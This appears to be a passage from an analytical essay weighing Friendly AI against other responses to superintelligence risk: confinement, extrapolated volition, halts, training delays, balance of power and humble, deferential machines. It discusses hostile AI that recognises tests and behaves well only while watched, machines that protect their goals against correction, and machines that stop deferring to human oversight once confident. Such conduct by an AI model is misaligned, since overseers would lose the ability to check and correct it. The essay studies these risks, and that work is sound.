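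The surveys are weaker evidence for the asymmetry argument than for danger from AI in general. A catastrophe in the institute's survey could come from people using AI to make a virus or from an AI error that escalated a nuclear crisis, without any machine outwitting humanity. One participant thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths involved human decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

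Even so, the superforecasters' 2.4% amounts to at least 20 million expected deaths at today's population, which is plenty of reason to look for ways to reduce the risk. A project that cut it by a tenth would prevent about 2 million of those expected deaths. But the size of the risk is no reason to fund a project that couldn't reduce it at all.

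## Friendly AI compared with other responses

Step 8 is that people should build Friendly AI. This doesn't follow from the danger alone. A Friendly AI would also have to be possible, and better than the other ways of avoiding the danger.

### The case for getting the goals right

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) compare a superintelligence to extraterrestrials who reach Earth. Such visitors would almost certainly be much more intelligent than we are, and our future would depend entirely on what they wanted. We may be able to choose the goals of our own machines, which we couldn't do with extraterrestrials.

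One alternative to Friendly AI is to confine the machine, for example by keeping it off the internet. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that confinement sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that we shouldn't be confident of winning. Confinement also restrains only the machines whose builders use it. If one team has built and confined a superintelligence, other teams are probably close behind, and some may be less careful. Muehlhauser and Bostrom would still use confinement as an extra precaution during development.

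The point about other teams also counts against Friendly AI, because building a benevolent machine doesn't stop a careless rival from building a different kind. One Friendly AI can protect everyone only if it comes early enough and is strong enough to deal with the others. Muehlhauser and Bostrom say only that it could do "enormous good", but in a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could help reduce or eliminate other threats to human survival, such as wars fought with nanotechnology. No other response to the danger offers that. But a machine that can stop every dangerous project on Earth has the power that makes a superintelligence frightening, so even a small error in its goals could be disastrous.

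Some people would accept being replaced by machines, which the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested thinking of as our "mind children". Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer that even someone willing to make that sacrifice would have to work hard to ensure the successors were worthwhile, and not just masses of hardware working on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has since helped to prove that hypothesis without taking anyone's resources, though it wasn't a superintelligence, and Alpöge was guiding it.

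### Coherent extrapolated volition

Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that if the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines and given them Greek values, the machines might still be defending slavery. Our own values presumably contain mistakes too, so Muehlhauser and Bostrom mention the idea of giving a machine a method for working out what we would value if we were wiser and knew more. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

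Yudkowsky explains "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You want the diamond and choose box A because you think it is there. It is actually in box B, so in a sense you want B. "Extrapolated" means that the machine would apply this idea to everything people want, working out what they would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. "Coherent" means that it would act only where these wishes largely agreed. Yudkowsky wanted objections to count for more than support, so that the machine would usually not intervene when people disagreed.

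But leaving things alone is also a choice. Suppose that three people have thought as long and as wisely as anyone could about what to do with a desert. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Ann: farm, city, wilderness
- Ben: city, wilderness, farm
- Carl: wilderness, farm, city

Two of the three people prefer a farm to a city, two prefer a city to wilderness, and two prefer wilderness to a farm. Whatever the machine does, most of them would prefer something else. If it does nothing, the desert stays a wilderness, although Ann and Ben would both rather have a city.

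Nobody knows how to calculate one person's extrapolated volition, let alone everyone's. Yudkowsky invented coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known goal for a Friendly AI, but he later wrote on Arbital that it is too complicated for the first advanced AI that anyone builds. He thought the first should have a limited task, and that coherent extrapolated volition might suit the second.

### Does the gap defeat the remedy?

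According to premises 2 and 3, a superintelligence could do things that people can't conceive of. If so, people may also be unable to give it goals that sensibly rank those things. A wider gap between its intelligence and ours makes it more important that the machine has good goals, but may also make those goals harder to specify.

The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, develops this objection by imagining that ants had somehow been able to choose the goals of humans. He assumes that the humans would faithfully pursue whatever goals they got. His seven fictional memoirs describe the results:

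| What the humans may do for the ants | Result |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The humans never study disease, and colonies collapse |
| Anything that gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters beside a colony | They farm anteaters and release them next to colonies |
| Study anything, but help only with the old tasks | They identify a deadly fungus but don't treat it |
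| Study anything, but only pass on information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Take only actions that the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants, who can never leave the Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues about what that is |

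The last memoir describes something close to coherent extrapolated volition. Human engineers send some ants off at nearly the speed of light so that the ants can watch other colonies develop faster. The council has decided that the ants would probably want this. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to whether they would, because ants who could understand the question would no longer be much like ants.

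He suggests that aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to do what people would want, might be "philosophy-complete". To do it really well, people would have to solve every other problem in philosophy. He doesn't think this makes the task hopeless, because computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly in a reasonable time.

The memoirs are better evidence that a wide gap in intelligence leads to missed opportunities than that it makes safety impossible. In four of them, colonies die of diseases that would have killed them even without humans. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. Someone who just wants humanity to survive might gladly settle for one of the dull outcomes. But the ants couldn't have foreseen the farms, or understood them afterwards, so they couldn't know which instructions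 were dangerous.

Defenders of Friendly AI can reply in part that people may need to understand only the machine's goals, not how it will achieve them, just as you can predict that a friend will get you to the airport even if you don't know the route. People could also set the machine's goals early, while it is still less capable than they are. If Omohundro is right that machines protect their goals, it would then keep those goals as it grew. But it would protect a mistaken goal just as firmly. And a rule such as "don't harm people" may be unclear for actions the builders can't think of, even if it is clear for all the ones they can.

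People would also have to check that the machine had the goals they intended. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a machine is hostile, and that a hostile machine would have a 90% chance of passing each test. If it passes 50 tests, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 0.5%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a hostile machine could recognise tests and behave well in all of them. Then the chance that it is hostile stays above 9%, however many tests it passes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

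pjeby, who defended the claim that AI is dangerous so briskly in 2010, had a different reason to doubt the remedy. People care about a huge number of separate things, pjeby wrote, and the principles they use to summarise them don't contain the details. Giving a machine those principles would be like giving a computer Aristotle's rules for drama and expecting plays that people would enjoy. pjeby added that every program of any size has bugs, and an AI is a big program. The comparison with plays has aged badly, since language models can now write a decent scene after learning from plays instead of rules. The remark about bugs hasn't.

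Conitzer also describes a less extreme danger, in which an AI might surpass people only in some ways, such as speed or engineering, and kill everyone with a new organism even though it understood the world less well than we do. This danger is enough for the lethal reading of the argument. People could probably understand most of that AI's options and say what they wanted from it. Friendly AI looks most feasible in this case, and least feasible if the gap between AI and people is as wide as the one between humans and ants.

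### Safe because they are weak

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their makers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

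This matters to the asymmetry argument because a weak machine does little damage whatever its goals are, so its good record is little evidence of how it would behave if it became much stronger. Safety that depends on weakness can't last as the gap grows, though safety that comes from good goals might. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the limited capabilities of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, so METR has now given a version of this reason in two successive years, for models of quite different strength.

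That reason may not hold much longer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers think AI itself is responsible for much of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

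### Not building it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, did more than anyone else to promote Friendly AI. But in January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and its priority became campaigning for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would put powerful computer chips under international supervision, and they suggest that the most anyone could own unsupervised might be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

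Yudkowsky still accepts the argument's first seven steps, but he has changed his view of how long it would take to get the AI's goals right and whether anyone will have that long. So someone can accept all of the argument's claims about the danger and still reject step 8, at least for now.

A halt requires the agreement of every country that could build a superintelligence, and inspectors who can tell whether those countries are complying. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on most technologies, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a fixed limit on chips would become less effective as AI methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after ten years eight chips could do what about 470,000 can do today. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well, which would be much harder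 to police.

Dario Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The concern about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a halt that they also join. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if everyone took part.

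### Slowing down

Amodei wants AI companies to go more slowly. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what the models can do. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) contrasts his view that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI with some people's view that the chance is fixed, as in a roll of dice. If he is right, extra time is valuable because people can use it to lower that chance.

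A six-week delay at one company may not provide much extra time, because it applies only to the first stage of training one model, and other companies can go on training theirs in the meantime. According to WPXI, Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But such a small gap also means a rival can soon take the place of a company that waits.

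*Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the training start. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risks.

Another of Amodei's measures, delaying the use of new models in AI research, may matter more in the long run. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, to keep models from building their own successors without human involvement.

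A fixed wait between generations of AI models has little effect unless progress is fast. If each generation takes 100 days to build, a 14-day wait makes that 114. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would make it 24, which is more than double. With a 60-day wait, there could be no more than about six generations a year, however quickly AI could build them. This would slow recursive self-improvement just when it might otherwise accelerate out of control. But the wait wouldn't help if a single generation brought an enormous improvement, or if some developer ignored the rule.

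AI companies can't easily slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints in full a letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

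The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Kokotajlo, has a more ambitious plan. It wants the United States and China to pause the most advanced AI research for a couple of years while monitoring each other for cheating, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Semafor's writer thinks existing AI could drive years of economic growth in the meantime, but finds the plan somewhat unrealistic politically. The first reactions to Amodei's September essay support the writer's doubts about the politics. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call to slow down, while Trump rejected it and the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook".

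### Several systems in balance

People might be safer if no AI system were strong enough to overpower the others. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether one system would get far ahead, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that intelligence consists largely of a vast number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so no single team could produce them all faster than everyone else together, and that teams would copy from one another or trade. He pointed out that farming and industry had each made the economy grow far faster without leaving one village or one factory in control of everything.

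During the debate, pjeby went from doubting that an AI would suddenly pull ahead to thinking it nearly inevitable once someone could build a decent AI with fairly modest computing power. Even Goertzel, the critic of the Scary Idea, strongly suspected that an AI as good as a smart computer scientist would take off quickly unless its builders had given it goals that prevented this. But he admitted he had no compelling argument for this view.

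So far, the leading companies have stayed close together, as Hanson expected. But AI is speeding up its own development, which was central to Yudkowsky's case. As development speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months can become much larger in ability. Suppose one company follows the same path as another, three months behind. If ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times ahead. So even if Hanson is right that rivals will keep copying each other, the leader might be able to overpower them before they catch up.

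Computer security shows that even rivals of equal strength don't guarantee safety. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models by February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners working on cyberdefence until making them generally available in June. He says that many companies secured their systems before models with similar hacking skills became widely available.

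Those defenders had a head start. Without one, defenders are at a disadvantage even if they are as strong as the attackers. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, and the defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. They would have only about a 37% chance of fixing all 100 in time. Most companies can recover from a break-in, but if an attack could kill everyone, a balance would work only if defence were much easier than attack.

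A balance of power among AI systems would protect people only if at least one strong system cared what happened to us or needed us for something. Otherwise, several systems that were each far stronger than humanity might keep the peace among themselves and divide up what humans own. Hanson's hope that law will protect people has the same weakness. A system that cared what happened to us would already be partway to Friendly AI.

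### Humble machines

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence could well cause human extinction, but doesn't think this is nearly certain. He proposes giving it a modest character instead of a complete set of correct values. A humble machine would take seriously that it might be wrong, like a philosophy professor who knows far more about Kant than the students but accepts that one of them might be right. A cautious machine would try small steps first and wait for the results. A multilateral machine would seek support from people and other AI systems before it acted, without manipulating them.

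Schwitzgebel's best argument is about the danger of everyone acting on their own judgement. Suppose that 100 superintelligences each have a 1% chance of mistakenly deciding that some disastrous action is a good idea, and that any one of them could carry it out alone. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If most of them had to agree first, the chance would be practically zero. But 100 copies of the same machine would tend to make the same mistakes, so he rightly wants AI systems with different designs and goals.

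He also gives a reason for even a very intelligent machine to be cautious. To predict another superintelligence, it might have to work through all of the other's reasoning while the other did the same to it, so neither could foresee the result. This doesn't help people much if there is only one superintelligence, since it would have no equal whose actions it couldn't predict.

A machine could also be humble because it wasn't sure what people wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine thinks a plan will do people 10 units of good with probability *p* and 10 units of harm otherwise. If it acts without asking, the expected benefit is 10(2*p* − 1). If it lets a person decide, and the person judges the plan correctly with probability *c*, the expected benefit is 10(*p* + *c* − 1), which is higher whenever *c* is greater than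 *p*. With *p* at 60% and *c* at 90%, asking is worth 5 and acting alone 2. But if the machine becomes 95% sure, asking is worth 8.5 and acting alone 9.

A machine that defers to people only because they know better will stop deferring once it is surer of its own judgement than of theirs. This would usually happen with machines much smarter than people, which are the ones the asymmetry argument is about. To keep them deferring, their builders would have to make them value human approval for its own sake, as Schwitzgebel suggests. They would also have to make sure that the approval reflected people's own judgement, because a machine much more persuasive than people might get them to agree to almost anything. Schwitzgebel's ban on manipulation is meant to prevent this, but people may find it hard to tell whether such a machine is manipulating them or just explaining things well.

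Humility can go wrong in other ways. Schwitzgebel suggests that a superintelligence influenced by Daoism might value humans as a nature lover values wild animals, and mostly leave them alone. A commenter replied that this attitude would give it almost unlimited licence to manage us. People who love wildlife fence it in, tag it and cull it, often for the good of the species. Vinge's objection to built-in rules also applies to humility, since a company whose AI waits for everyone's approval may lose business to one whose AI doesn't.

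Still, a humble machine may be easier to describe than one that pursues humanity's extrapolated volition. Its builders wouldn't need to know what the best future looks like, only how to make a machine that doesn't impose one. But they would still have to give it the right motives and check that it had them.
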